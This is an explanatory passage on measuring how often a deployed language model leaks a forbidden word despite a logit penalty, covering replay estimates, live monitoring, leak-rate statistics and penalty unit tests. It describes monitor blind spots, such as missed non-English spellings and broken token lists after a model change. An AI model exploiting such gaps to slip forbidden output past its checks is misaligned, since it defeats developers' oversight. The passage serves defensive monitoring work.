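A developer could replay old prompts with the logit penalty on and add up the residual probabilities instead of counting leaks. The sample would include requests for the forbidden word at about their real frequency, which invented test prompts rarely do. But if the old conversations took place without the penalty, the model's earlier answers may already contain the word, which makes it more likely to recur. The replay would then overestimate the leak rate. Using only the first message of each conversation avoids this but misses leaks that build up over several turns.

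Outside researchers can use public conversations to make these estimates. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic.

### The limits of monitoring

Monitoring means searching the live system's output for forbidden outputs. It covers users' actual prompts and the software that answers them, including faults nobody has thought of. For a common string in a large service, it also takes little extra work, since the text already exists.

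However, a monitor counts only the leaks it detects. One that used a list of English spellings would have missed "онлайн", however much traffic it checked. Privacy rules also limit what people can check by hand. Anthropic says that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults, and that its routine evaluations missed the problems users reported. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing fault from August 5 to September 4.

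Conditions also change during the count. In the OpenAI data, the typical variation in a behavior's rate within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, may explain part of this. A change of model can also break the penalty, which refers to tokens by number, because the new model may number them differently. If it does, the old list would penalize unrelated tokens and leave the forbidden word untouched, which is a fault with *f* equal to 1.

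User reports can reveal some leaks that other methods miss, especially those that a search can't recognize. The Codex team changed its feedback tool to let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and then worked through more than 100 reports a day. But a count of reports doesn't give a leak rate without the total number of outputs, and users can't report a leak if they don't know the output is forbidden.

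### Comparing an estimated rate with a monitored one

A developer can adapt the replay experiment to find out whether a served system leaks as often as the estimate implies. All three steps need the same definition of a leak and the same text search:

1. Take a random sample of recent prompts and estimate the leak rate on a copy of the model that gives access to the token probabilities.
2. Send the same prompts through the live service and count the leaks. A clear difference from step 1 points to the software.
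3. Count leaks in live traffic over the following weeks. A difference from step 2 points to a change in the prompts or a later change in the system.

If the estimate is 15 leaking generations per million, with a relative standard error of 20%, and the search finds 90% of leaks, the developer should expect to find 27 in two million live generations. The standard deviation is 5.2 from chance variation in the count and 5.4 from uncertainty in the estimate, or 7.5 combined. A count from about 12 to 42 is compatible with the estimate, but a count of 60 is not. The range is wider if leaks cluster by user or hour.

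Strong penalties make faults easier to detect. If the estimated leak rate is 0.1 per million generations and a fault adds five per million, a million live generations have a 96% chance of containing at least two leaks, compared with about 0.5% without the fault.

The developer can also investigate each leak by recomputing the residual probability at the step where it occurred, provided that the log includes the token numbers and the penalty. In *S* steps, the expected number of leaks at steps with a residual probability below *x* is at most *S* × *x*. Two million generations of 500 tokens have a billion steps, so we would expect at most 0.001 leaks at steps with a residual probability below 10⁻¹². Even one such leak is strong evidence that the penalty was off or the sampler was faulty. A leak at a step with a residual probability of 0.3 is consistent with a working penalty, and the remedy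 is a larger penalty.

Step 2 may need too many generations to catch a rare fault, but testing the penalty directly takes less compute. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code in isolation. For a penalty, such a test could send a prompt that the model almost always answers with the forbidden token, with a penalty of 30 and a limit of one output token. At a forbidden mass of 0.9999, the residual probability is about one in a billion, so any leak almost certainly means a fault. About 300,000 of these requests give a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one request in 100,000. The requests should be spread over accounts, regions and days, because faults are not spread evenly across them.

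If a search of live traffic finds fewer leaks than expected, the estimate may be too high, or the search may be missing some. The developer can measure what share the search finds by adding texts with known leaks, in several spellings and languages, to the monitored stream. This works only for the variants the developer thinks to add.
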